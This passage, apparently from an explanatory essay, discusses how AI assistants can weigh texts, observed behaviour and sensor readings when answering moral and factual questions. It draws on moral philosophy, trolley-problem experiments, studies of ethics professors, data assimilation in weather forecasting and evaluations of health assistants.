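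The examples don't favour either answer. The user might really care about formal language, just as the canteen customer might really prefer cake. The score therefore shows which explanation the models default to. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a perfect overlap between value and style is a worst case, and that predicting from the value is not always reasonable. In their checks of the material, people who were told which value the user preferred predicted the choice correctly 91 per cent of the time. Those checks don't show how people would do if they had to work out the value from examples. The models are also more than a year old.

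The models did badly even with the explicit instruction, which is more worrying because the instruction removed most of the ambiguity. They did well when the prompt named the values in each option, which suggests that they had trouble recognising the value behind a series of choices. A written reason, such as "I chose her because she explains the treatment", would make that value clear.

### Whether to take a moral answer on trust

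It may be a mistake to accept even an accurate moral answer on someone else's word. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may know it is wrong, but Eleanor can't explain why or work out whether the same reasons apply to fish. She lacks moral understanding, which Hills thinks people need to act well for the right reasons.

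Sarah McGrath raises a problem with identifying moral experts. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but there is no independent way to check a moral adviser's judgments. Hume's test of judging witnesses by their past record is therefore hard to apply. Tests of a model's accuracy on moral questions have the same weakness, because testers can only compare its answers with people's answers.

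Other philosophers defend moral testimony. Paulina Sliwa (2012) points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, especially when their own interests might cloud their judgement, and that this seems sensible. David Enoch (2014) argues that when someone else is more likely to be right, insisting on your own judgement puts other people at greater risk of being wronged. Both replies are convincing when you have good grounds to trust a friend's judgement. A user has much weaker grounds for trusting a model, particularly on a question unlike any it has answered before.

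Hills's objection is much weaker when an answer comes with reasons. If the friend explains how farm animals suffer and why that matters, Eleanor can judge the argument for herself and apply it to fish. Using a model for moral arguments is therefore easier to justify than using it for verdicts.

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium gives text a larger role. A person starts from considered moral judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. Where the two conflict, the person revises one or the other until they fit. For example, someone might hold that employers may set any shift their workers agree to, but also judge that a shift leaving five hours for sleep is wrong even if the workers consent. That person has to limit the principle or give up the judgement.

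On Rawls's account, people's moral judgements are the right data, and writing contains an enormous number of them. Jiang and colleagues cite his framework as the basis for Delphi. But Rawls meant judgements that people make calmly, with knowledge of the facts and without a personal stake. A crowd worker's verdict on a one-line description of a stranger's quarrel hardly meets that standard, and neither does an angry forum post. A community could also make its prejudices fit together perfectly, and the critic Richard Brandt argued that fitting beliefs together does not make them credible if they were not credible to begin with.

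Sentimentalists such as Hume trace moral judgement to feeling. On their view, judging an act cruel partly means disapproving of it, so a judge without feelings is like a colour-blind person who has memorised which fruits are red. Such a judge could still say accurately what most people would condemn, but would struggle with new cases, where nobody has yet written down a reaction. The newer models that Chlapanis and colleagues tested named too few emotions when describing words such as "justice", which is consistent with this worry. But strong feeling also makes people partial, and a reader can assess an argument without knowing whether its author felt anything.

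### Whose morality the text records

Moral writing over-represents the people who could write and publish. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. Slaveholders' defences of slavery survive in sermons, laws and newspapers, but there are far fewer accounts by enslaved people. A model that learned from these texts in proportion to their volume would give the slaveholders' views too much weight.

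Yu and colleagues cite evidence that English-centred training text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that the skew may persist when a model works in several languages. So an answer to a question asked in Hindi may not reflect what people in India think. An assistant can also present a local view as universal by not saying whose view it is.

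People also write to look good. Someone who posts about a family quarrel usually gives the version in which they behaved well, and readers judge it without hearing the other side. Companies publish codes of ethics but seldom publish records of the meetings in which they ignored them. Showing how far people act on the values they profess requires evidence of their conduct. The immediate danger is that a model trained on such writing learns an unusually flattering picture of what people value. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models, like people, gave socially desirable answers to surveys.

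Finally, combining many views into one answer can lose information. If half of a group thinks a doctor must tell a dying patient the truth and half thinks the doctor must not, averaging their views gives the answer that it doesn't matter, which none of them believes. Taking the majority view can be just as misleading. Suppose three people agree that a night shift is wrong only if it seriously harms the workers and they had no real choice about it.

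| | Serious harm? | No real choice? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view contradicts itself even though each person is consistent. A model trained on the majority answer to each question would learn that both conditions hold and that the shift is not wrong. Adding more annotators would not remove the problem, but keeping each person's answers together would, because the model could then report that people disagree and what they disagree about.

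### Judging a moral answer that rests on text

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether an employer may set shifts that leave five hours for sleep, and it replies that most people would find this unacceptable.

The user should first find out whose view the answer reports. "Most people" could mean American survey respondents, labour lawyers or people who post on forums about their jobs. If the assistant can cite a survey or a statute, the user can check it like any other retrieved document. A statute settles what the law requires, and a survey shows what its respondents thought, but neither settles whether the shifts are wrong. If the assistant can't say whose view it is, the user should treat the claim as a guess. Asking who would disagree, and why, often brings out a position that the first answer lost by combining many views into one.

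The answer then gives its reasons. "Tired workers have more accidents" is a factual claim that the user can check against injury records. "An employer shouldn't profit from a risk that workers can't refuse" is a moral principle that the user can test on other cases, such as deep-sea fishing or military service. If the user can't accept what the principle implies in those cases, they have to revise either the principle or the judgement about the shifts. Without reasons, the user can't make these checks and is in the same position as Eleanor.

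The last check is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. The company's name, the order of the options and a formal tone shouldn't matter, but whether the workers asked for the shift or whether they drive lorries should. An answer is suspect if it changes with irrelevant details or stays the same whichever relevant ones the user changes. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed similar tests in *Nature* in 2026, because a model can give acceptable moral answers without basing them on the considerations that matter.

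The form of the question needs the same care. Mahajan and colleagues asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in at least 48 per cent of comparisons, and some models always did. Requiring a yes or no would have hidden this. Whether neutral answers are allowed also affects how well a model's general statements predict its choices in particular dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the general questions allowed them. A user who has received a firm yes or no should therefore ask again, allow "it depends" as an answer, and ask what it depends on.

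## Answering moral questions from conduct and its effects

Observation can supply moral evidence that writing often lacks. Records of conduct show whether people keep the rules they claim to follow, and measurements show what an act does to those it affects, including those who can't write about it. A more ambitious claim is that conduct reveals people's values, which an AI system could then serve.

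### One mouse or five

Much of what psychologists know about moral choices comes from written dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether people act as they say they would.

The researchers had 192 students read ten written dilemmas and rate how appropriate it would be in each to harm one person to save several. A week or two later, each student entered a laboratory with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said what they would do.

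In the laboratory, 16 per cent of students let the shock go to the five mice, compared with 34 per cent of those who only read about the choice. Students were therefore more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when they thought the mice were real. Their ratings of the ten dilemmas predicted their answers about the imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relation). For the real mice the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily have arisen by chance.

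The second result is weaker than it looks. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that finding a significant relation in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said the study was too small for that test. The real choice also left little to predict, because 84 per cent of the students pressed the button.

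Another problem is that the students doubted the shocks were real. On average they were 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, so the choice was only partly real to them. Still, most felt very uncomfortable. Only 12 were certain that the mice were safe, and excluding them did not change the results.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford raise the most important objection for moral questions, which is that the researchers who ran the laboratory experiment did not collect the students' moral judgements about the choice they faced. A student could have pressed the button while thinking it wrong, or held back out of panic while thinking it right.

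### Real shocks and real money

Later studies with real consequences found that written answers predict conduct to some extent. For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn and colleagues had 794 people choose whether to let two human volunteers receive a painful but safe shock or redirect it to a third. The paper reports that answers to written dilemmas "moderately predict" these choices, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

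Each participant then watched the volunteers receive the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Many explained that they had been thinking about fairness over time. Others said that pain was easier to bear in company, or that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. From the button presses alone, those who switched would seem to have changed their minds about whether one person should suffer for two. Researchers needed the participants' explanations to find out which principle, if any, they were acting on.

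In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) put 301 people in charge of other participants' one-dollar bonuses, drawn as money bags on trolley tracks. All 301 had answered written trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the smallest loss of life were about 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the smallest loss of money. However, earlier answers did not reliably predict who would pull the lever when doing so destroyed more bonuses than it saved. A dollar is a small stake, so the result may not carry over to serious harm.

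A model that has read thousands of answers to moral dilemmas has some evidence about what people would do, but probably not much about any one person. If a user asks how colleagues would act when reporting a manager could get them fired, records of what employees did in similar cases would be better evidence than a survey about an imaginary manager.

### Do ethics professors keep their own rules?

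Philosophers who specialise in ethics write much of what a model can read about right and wrong. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 198 of them, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, keeping in touch with one's mother and eating meat.

The clearest gap concerned meat. Of the ethicists, 60 per cent said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported eating meat at their previous evening meal. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), an earlier report of the survey, found no issue on which the ethicists behaved significantly better than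 both comparison groups. It adds that stated views and conduct were more closely related among ethicists than in the other two groups for voting, but less closely for charity.

Most of these answers were self-reports. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) measured conduct directly by checking whether professors answered e-mails that appeared to come from students, and compared this with what the professors said they did and thought they should do. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, reports that ethicists answered 62 per cent of the messages and professors outside philosophy 58 per cent, which is not a significant difference. It also reports that professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of student e-mails answered 64.3 per cent of the study's messages.

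Part of that last gap may have an innocent explanation, since a spam filter can stop a message and a professor may recognise one as fake. Even so, the gap shows why a study of conduct should not rely on what people report about themselves. Much research on values relies on such self-reports, as Boyd, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Values in Words*. They asked 767 people to write about their values and about everything they had done in the past week. They argue that standard values questionnaires are only weakly related to everyday behaviour, and that people's own descriptions of their values predict it better. But they also measured behaviour from what participants wrote about themselves.

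Schönegger and Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and, like earlier research in the United States, found no general sign that ethicists behaved better than other professors. Vegetarianism was an exception, as ethicists held stricter views about eating meat and reported eating less of it. On some other matters, their views were more lenient than their colleagues'. Studying ethics may have led the ethicists to eat less meat, but the survey can't rule out that people who avoid meat are drawn to ethics.

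None of this shows that the ethicists are wrong about meat. The strength of an argument against eating meat doesn't depend on what its author eats, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking kills. Conduct counts against a rule mainly when it shows that people can't follow the rule even when they try, because a rule that nobody can follow is a poor guide to action. Evidence about conduct also corrects answers about what people do. A model trained only on the ethicists' opinions would predict that they eat differently from their colleagues.

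### Effects on those who write nothing

Measurements can show that an accepted practice harms someone who can't object to it. In the 1980s many doctors still operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia. Some doubted that babies felt pain as adults do, and others feared that the drugs would kill them. In 1987 the doctor Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a trial in *The Lancet* of 16 premature babies having surgery on a blood vessel near the heart. As was common practice, all received nitrous oxide and a drug to stop them moving. Eight also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The eight without fentanyl had much larger rises in stress hormones during surgery and more complications afterwards.

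Stress hormones can rise in an unconscious patient, so the trial did not prove that the babies felt pain, but the complications were still a good reason to change the practice. Doctors already believed that they should not hurt a baby needlessly, so they did not need a new moral principle. They had been mistaken about the effects of their practice, and the trial corrected that mistake better than any collection of medical opinion from the time would have.

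Similarly, researchers who study animals cannot observe a feeling, so they look for signs of it, such as injuries, hormone levels, heart rate or a change in how the animal moves. To test whether a sign is related to pain, they check whether it appears after an injury and fades with a painkiller. They can also give the animal a choice and observe which option it takes.

Broiler chickens, which farmers raise for meat, grow so fast that many become lame. An observer can't tell from a limp whether walking hurts or the leg simply doesn't work well. In a study from 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues taught lame and healthy broilers to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained the painkiller carprofen, and then offered them both at once. The lame birds chose more of the drugged feed than the healthy ones did, and the lamer a bird was, the larger the share of drugged feed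 it ate. The drug also improved the lame birds' walking.

This is good evidence that lameness hurts, because a bird that felt nothing would have less reason to prefer the drug. But carprofen also reduces inflammation, so the birds might have come to prefer the drugged feed because it made walking easier, whether or not they were in pain. Some sceptics argue that an animal could learn to choose a drug without any conscious experience. The biologist Marian Dawkins suggests that researchers can avoid that dispute in much of animal welfare science by asking whether animals are healthy and have what they want. Her approach makes the measurements easier to agree on, although many people care about a chicken's welfare only because they think it can suffer.

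Signs from the body are ambiguous too. The hormone cortisol rises in a stallion when someone restrains it and when it mates. A high reading therefore shows that the animal is aroused, but the observer needs to know what was happening to judge whether that is bad for it. If an AI system reports "stress" from a sensor in a barn, the system or its designers have already judged that the arousal is bad for the animal.

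Health and wants can also conflict. Broilers allowed to eat as much as they like grow faster, and more of them go lame. If the farmer restricts their feed, they have healthier legs but are hungry. More precise measurements would show how lame and how hungry the birds are in each case, but not how much lameness a bird should endure to avoid hunger, or whether cheaper meat could justify either.

### From what is to what ought to be

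In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second follow from the first. The baby trial shows where the gap lies:

- Surgery without a strong painkiller harms babies, and doctors can safely prevent this.
- Doctors ought to prevent serious harm to their patients when they safely can.
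- So doctors ought to give babies a strong painkiller.

The trial supports the first statement, but the conclusion also depends on the second, which no hormone test could establish. People often overlook the second statement because hardly anyone disputes it, and they notice it only when they disagree, as they do about chickens.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would make him feel worse, while clear liquids would help. Railton defines what is good for Lonnie as what a fully informed and rational version of Lonnie would want him to want in his actual situation. Because that depends on facts about Lonnie's body and mind, observation can show that he is wrong about his own good. If he drinks water and recovers, that is evidence that water was good for him.

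Railton extends this to morality. On his account, an arrangement is morally right if it would be rational to approve of it while counting everyone's interests equally. A society that ignores some people's interests tends to produce discontent and unrest, which can push it to take those interests into account. An observer can record unrest. The shift workers with five hours for sleep might fall ill, resign or strike, and on Railton's view each would be evidence about whether the shifts are wrong, though not proof.

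Railton proposes an account of what "good" and "right" refer to, much as chemists discovered what "water" refers to, and asks whether it explains more than its rivals do. He does not claim to deduce "ought" from "is" by logic alone. A critic in the spirit of G. E. Moore can accept every fact about what an informed Lonnie would want and still ask whether those things are good. A critic can also ask why everyone's interests should count equally, since many societies have denied that they do. The account also barely covers people whose society keeps them too frightened to protest.

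Railton's more modest conclusion holds despite these objections. Almost every moral view gives some weight to how people fare, so evidence about how they fare bears on almost every practical moral question. For example, injury records can refute the claim that the night shifts do no harm.

### Preferences as evidence and as a target

Suppose an ethicist who condemns eating meat orders a steak. The order alone doesn't show whether she acted against her values, values the steak more than she admits, or has changed her mind. Anyone who calls it a lapse assumes that her considered view represents her better than her appetite does. That assumption is normative, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that even a complete record of her meals could not replace it.

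In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what these are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them, though not take it at face value. A machine that is uncertain about our preferences has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. Russell also counts the written record as evidence, since so much of it describes people doing things and other people getting upset about them. Writing a letter of complaint is also a form of behaviour, and it shows that the author minded enough to write.

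Russell acknowledges that people make mistakes. When the Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move against the program AlphaGo, it would have been absurd to infer that he wanted to lose. We can easily reject that inference because we know that Go players try to win. People have no such agreed aim when they decide how to spend an evening, so a machine observing them needs some other way to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice.

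Other researchers doubt that preferences are the right target, even if a machine could identify them. In the best-known case for this view, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue that a ranking of options leaves out the values and reasons behind it, and that people can have values they cannot place on a single scale. For example, a daughter choosing between her career and caring for her father may have no fixed rate of trading one for the other that a machine could discover.

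People's preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two long-standing objections. People may want something because they are misinformed, as Lonnie was, or because they have adapted to having few options. A worker who has never had a job with regular hours may say she doesn't mind night shifts. A system that acted on that preference would help keep her on night shifts.

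Zhi-Xuan and co-authors suggest that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects could agree on. Li illustrates this with a hospital, where nurses may put more weight on holistic care and doctors on accurate diagnosis, but both work under shared principles such as respect for a patient's autonomy. Averaging the two groups' preferences could produce a system that suits neither profession.

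Russell could reply that preferences, as he uses the term, cover everything people care about, including how a hospital treats them. That answers much of the objection, but it makes preferences harder to infer from behaviour, because a person rarely gets to choose between whole systems of medical ethics. The alternative, agreeing on standards, requires somebody to decide who takes part, and groups with little time or organisation may have little say. Under either approach, records of conduct are useful evidence of what people care about, but they aren't enough to determine which of those wishes a system should serve.

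### A man who wants to stop gambling

An invented case shows how these problems meet. A man keeps a diary, bets through an app and wears a wristband that measures heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance. He asks an assistant with access to all three records, "Do I really want to stop gambling?" Over the past thirty days:

| Record | What it contains | What it supports | What it leaves open |
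|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 14 entries that say he wants to stop | He often judges that he should stop | Whether he would judge the same at other times |
| Transaction log | 18 deposits totalling £1,150, 13 of them after 11 p.m. | He kept gambling, mostly late at night | Why he did, and what he bet elsewhere |
| Wristband | Raised heart rate and skin conductance during 16 of the 18 sessions | Gambling arouses him | Whether he was thrilled, anxious or both |

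The diary records a stated preference, and he had little reason to lie in it. But 12 of the 14 entries date from the morning after a deposit, so he may write about gambling mainly when he regrets it. The diary may therefore exaggerate his wish to stop, or he may see his situation most clearly in the morning, with the money gone and the excitement over. Judging by the dates alone, both readings are equally reasonable.

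His behaviour alone is as divided as his diary and deposits are together. An economist who relied on revealed preference might conclude from the deposits that he prefers gambling to keeping his money, but the log also shows that he set a weekly deposit limit of £20 on the 3rd and removed it on the 12th. Setting the limit was an action too, and he gave something up by doing it, since it stopped him from doing what he would later want to do.

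The wristband adds the least evidence. Skin conductance, like the stallion's cortisol, rises with both excitement and distress. If the gambler also slept badly after each session, or his heart rate stayed high for hours, that would be some evidence that gambling was bad for him. It would still not be evidence about what he wants, because people knowingly do many things that make them sleep worse.

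The assistant can safely tell him that he has often written that he wants to stop, that he once acted on it, and that he has continued to gamble. Telling him "You don't really want to stop" or "you are addicted" would go beyond the evidence. To diagnose an addiction, a clinician would need to know more, such as whether he lies about his gambling or has put a job or relationship at risk. Even then, the diagnosis would rest partly on a judgement about which consequences count as harm.

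Railton's test suggests better questions for the assistant to ask. Does the man know how much he has lost over the year? How did he feel during the nine days when the limit was in force? What would he want for a brother in the same position? His answers would still be testimony, but he would now be giving them with the figures in front of him. They might show that he wants to bet £20 a week with friends and never alone at night, which is neither "stop" nor "carry on".

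We also can't tell from the records what anyone else should do. If the rent money is gone, he may owe it to his children to stop, even if he would rather continue. Even if his deposits show that an app's midnight offers work, whether the app may keep sending them to him depends on how companies should treat people.

Someone has to decide which of the man's conflicting choices about gambling should prevail. A person who signs up for GamStop, Britain's online self-exclusion scheme, chooses a minimum period and can't cancel before it ends, so the earlier decision to stop overrides any later wish to bet. Many people would defend that rule, partly because the person agreed to it in advance. An assistant that blocked the man's deposits because of his diary entries would be overriding his later choices without that agreement.

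## Combining documents, sensors and behaviour in one answer

No formula could settle what the gambler wanted, because his diary, deposits and heart rate recorded different things. Many factual questions are easier, since several sources bear on the same quantity. A person or an assistant can then work through six steps:

1. Name the claim exactly, including the person, place and time.
2. Start from the source closest to it.
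3. Estimate how far each source is usually wrong, and in which direction.
4. Check whether the sources could share an error.
5. Combine the ones that estimate the same quantity.
6. State what the answer rests on.

"How long did I sleep last night?" is about one night, so the answer starts from the wristband. "Do I sleep enough?" also depends on research into how much sleep people need. The kind of claim usually determines where to start:

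| Claim | Best source | Typical failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fact (how much sleep adults need) | Published research | Disappointing studies never appeared | Look in a trial registry |
| Particular physical fact (last night's sleep) | A sensor that was there | It measured a proxy | Compare a different kind of sensor |
| What a law or contract requires | The text in force | A later version replaced it | Search for amendments and rulings |
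| What people do | Logs of their actions | The log covers only some people or options | Ask who and what it left out |
| What someone wants | Their own words together with their choices | A habit passes for a wish | Ask them, with the record in front of them |
| What someone ought to do | Arguments, plus measured effects | A common opinion passes for a reason | Try the principle on other cases |

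### Weighting by precision

Suppose population studies show that adults sleep 7.0 hours a night on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.0 hour. A wristband recorded 5.8 hours last night, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 hours. The precision of each source is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, so the studies have a precision of 1 and the band has a precision of 4. The combined estimate weights each figure by its precision:

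(1 × 7.0 + 4 × 5.8) / (1 + 4) = 6.04 hours

If the errors are independent, no other weighted average of the two figures has a smaller variance. The standard deviation of the result is 1/√5, or about 0.45 hours, slightly smaller than that of the band alone.

Other people's sleep should change an estimate of one person's night, because nights of 6.3 hours are more common than nights of 5.3. A reading of 5.8 is therefore more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate. A few months of the person's own records would be a better starting point than the population average.

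The band may also have a bias, an error that repeats every night. If nobody knows its direction and its standard deviation is 0.5, the two variances add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The band's precision falls from 4 to 2, and the estimate becomes:

(1 × 7.0 + 2 × 5.8) / (1 + 2) = 6.2 hours

Knowing the direction of a bias is much more useful than having a vague doubt about the band. If laboratory tests show that the band typically adds half an hour for sleepers like this one, the user should subtract that half hour before combining the figures. With the original precisions, the corrected reading of 5.3 hours and the population figure of 7.0 combine to 5.64 hours, so the known overcount lowers the estimate, whereas a vague doubt would raise it. The population figure needs a similar correction if it comes from people's own reports.

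A second band of the same model adds little. If it also shows 5.8 hours and has the same bias as the first, the estimate moves only from 6.20 to 6.13 hours. The second band is like a copied news report because it repeats the first one's bias, although its random errors are independent. The diary and phone log can also count time awake in bed as sleep, as the band does.

Precision weighting works only for sources that estimate the same quantity. A phone log records how long the phone went untouched, so someone has to convert that into an estimate of sleep before averaging it with other sleep estimates. A diary entry that reads "stop" and an £80 deposit can't be meaningfully averaged, so an assistant should report both.

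An assistant could give the sleep estimate like this: "You probably slept about six hours, give or take half an hour. The estimate comes mostly from your wristband, which can mistake lying still for sleep, and partly from how long adults usually sleep."

### How weather forecasters do it

Weather centres combine sources in this way every day, for the whole atmosphere, in a process called data assimilation. They start with a short forecast from the previous run and correct it with new observations:

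corrected state = forecast + gain × (observation − reading the forecast implies)

In symbols:

x_a = x_b + K[y − H(x_b)]

Here x_b is the forecast state, y is the set of observations, x_a is the corrected state and H is the observation operator. *Part I Observation Processing*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that H converts the model's state into the equivalent of each observation so that the two can be compared. For example, many satellites measure radiation instead of temperature, so H calculates the radiation that the forecast atmosphere would give off.

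The gain, K, determines how far an observation moves the forecast. For one quantity that an instrument measures directly:

K = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance)

With the population average as the forecast, K is 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The formula gives 7.0 + 0.8 × (5.8 − 7.0), which is again 6.04 hours. In a real system K is a huge matrix, so a pressure reading at one place can also correct the wind forecast nearby.

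Instruments alone would leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, and many don't measure the quantities a forecast needs. The model fills those gaps by carrying forward information from earlier observations. But its errors grow with time, so without new readings it would drift away from the real weather. Even Aardvark Weather was trained largely on data that combined observations with model output.

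Forecasters also reject readings. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY50R1 Part 1 Observations* describes screening decisions throughout the process, from blocklists to checks that need a forecast for comparison. One such check asks whether the gap between reading and forecast is too large for their combined error:

expected gap = √(forecast variance + observation variance)

For the sleeper, the expected gap is 1.12 hours. The band's reading is 1.2 hours below the average, which is close to that gap and so unremarkable. A reading of one hour would be below the average by more than five times the expected gap, and the user should then check whether the battery died.

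Readings from a severe storm can look like those from a broken instrument, so rejecting suspicious readings outright is risky. *An adaptive quality control procedure for data assimilation* (2017) describes an alternative that gradually raises the assumed error of a suspicious observation, so that it counts for less. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, discuss a penalty that, for large gaps between a reading and the model, grows in proportion to the gap instead of its square, which leaves a surprising reading some influence.

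Repeated readings from one instrument also need care because they can share the same error. A barometer that reads slightly high will probably do so every hour, but it still shows correctly whether pressure is falling. Järvinen, Andersson and Bouttier (1999), in *Variational assimilation of time sequences of surface observations with serially correlated errors*, therefore gave less weight to a station's average and relatively more to its changes over time. A wristband with a consistent error can likewise show that someone slept an hour less than usual, even if its total is wrong.

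### Health assistants that use records and research

Health assistants combine sources much less formally. A language model typically receives medical text and sensor summaries and writes an answer without calculating any weights. AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to analyse medical records, wellness apps and wearable data, and that Anthropic offers similar features. Both companies say people shouldn't use these tools for diagnosis.

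Geoffrey Fowler, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, gave ChatGPT Health ten years of Apple Watch data and asked it to grade his heart health. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026), the chatbot gave him an F, and when he repeated the question, his grades ranged from F to B. His doctor dismissed the result and said his risk was very low.

Storyboard18's *ChatGPT health misjudges Apple watch data in early real-world test* (2026) describes several errors behind the grades. The assistant relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, a measure of fitness that usually needs a laboratory test to be accurate. It did not consistently use Fowler's recent blood tests. It also treated shifts in his resting heart rate as medically meaningful, although they coincided with his switching to newer watches. Weather centres guard against that kind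 of mistake, and ECMWF has used automatic warnings of sudden changes in data quality since 2008. Fowler's test covered one person and an early version of the product, and OpenAI said it was working on consistency.

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger evaluation of a Google research system that divides the work among three cooperating agents built on Gemini. One writes and runs code to analyse personal data, one searches the web and medical literature and interprets the findings, and one coaches the user.

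The researchers tested the second agent on survey answers, wearable data and laboratory results from 30 people. Five doctors compared its summaries with those from Gemini alone, without knowing which was which. They judged that the agent connected findings across kinds of data 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Gemini. They found its citations credible 78 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for Gemini's.

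The search tools improved the agent's medical knowledge less. It scored 83.6 per cent on more than 2,000 exam questions, compared with 81.8 per cent for Gemini alone. In another test, ordinary users' ratings of trustworthiness rose from 39 to 97 per cent, while their ratings of whether answers were grounded in the data fell slightly, from 98.6 to 95.6 per cent. The citations may have increased users' trust much more than they improved accuracy.

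The system also failed in ways that matter for combining sources. The data agent scored only about two-thirds of the marks for checking whether enough data was available, though Gemini alone scored 5 per cent. The data agent's code still failed about a fifth of the tests after repeated attempts. The medical agent left its reasoning incomplete in 8.5 per cent of interactions, and its web searches returned conflicting information. Heydari and colleagues suggest limiting searches to selected health sites or telling users which source is more reliable.

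Gemini played the users in 150 conversations that tested the full system. Five health and fitness experts ranked the full system best of three in 80 per cent of comparisons, while ordinary readers did so in 49 per cent. The full system took 205 seconds to respond on average, compared with 36 for a single agent. The study did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's behaviour over time.

*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which a Google health agent beat Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17 per cent of its summaries.

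Ratings of whole answers are an imprecise measure. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (2026) found fairly low agreement among its human raters. In *WearableQA* (2026), by contrast, half of the 16 question types require a calculation from real wearable records, such as finding a trend, and half require a judgement about health. This split helps to show whether a model made an error in reading the data or in interpreting it.

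### When a reading and the literature conflict

A reading of 5.8 hours of sleep doesn't conflict with an average of 7.0. If sleep follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.0, about one night in nine is that short. A reading conflicts with the literature when the literature makes it very unlikely. The AI then has to judge whether a faulty reading or a real event explains it better.

Suppose someone's resting heart rate drops by eight beats a minute on the day they start wearing a new watch. If one new watch in five shifts the figure that much, and a real change this sudden happens on one day in 500, the watch is 100 times more likely to be the explanation. If they hadn't changed watches or updated the software, the possibility of a real change would deserve much more attention. A reading that would mean danger if true needs an immediate check even when it is probably false, as a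 gas alarm does.

Research can also cast doubt on a reading that looks perfectly normal, such as an oximeter reading of 95 per cent on dark skin.

A reading should outweigh the literature when the claim is about a single case, the instrument has recently passed calibration, and a different kind of instrument gives a matching result. Overturning a general claim takes many such readings. In 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which atmospheric models had not predicted. A NASA program had flagged similarly low satellite values as possible errors. Scientists accepted the loss because ground and satellite instruments both measured it and the low values returned each spring.

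Some developers write rules in advance for handling conflicts between sources. *SuperSenseDoctor* (2026) describes a health monitor that uses contactless sensors. In 24 test cases where the sensors disagreed, the researchers specified which one the program should use, or that it should use neither, and it complied in 23. This shows that the program follows its rules, but the rules could still be wrong.

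### Testing whether a source affects the answer

A model may list sources below an answer without having used them. An auditor can check any kind of source the same way as a retrieved document, by changing or removing it and asking again. The auditor should first write down how the answer ought to change, and ask the original question several times to see how much the answer varies when the sources stay the same. Fowler's grades varied so much that a single changed answer would have shown nothing.

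For the original sleep figures, without the possible bias, the auditor could try these changes:

- Change the band's reading from 5.8 to 7.8 hours. The estimate should rise from 6.04 to 7.64.
- Remove the band. The estimate should return to 7.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the assistant should say that it has no measurement of last night.
- Remove the population studies. The estimate should be 5.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
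- Add a second copy of the population studies. Nothing should change.
- Change the date on the band's record to last week. The assistant should stop using it as a measurement of last night.

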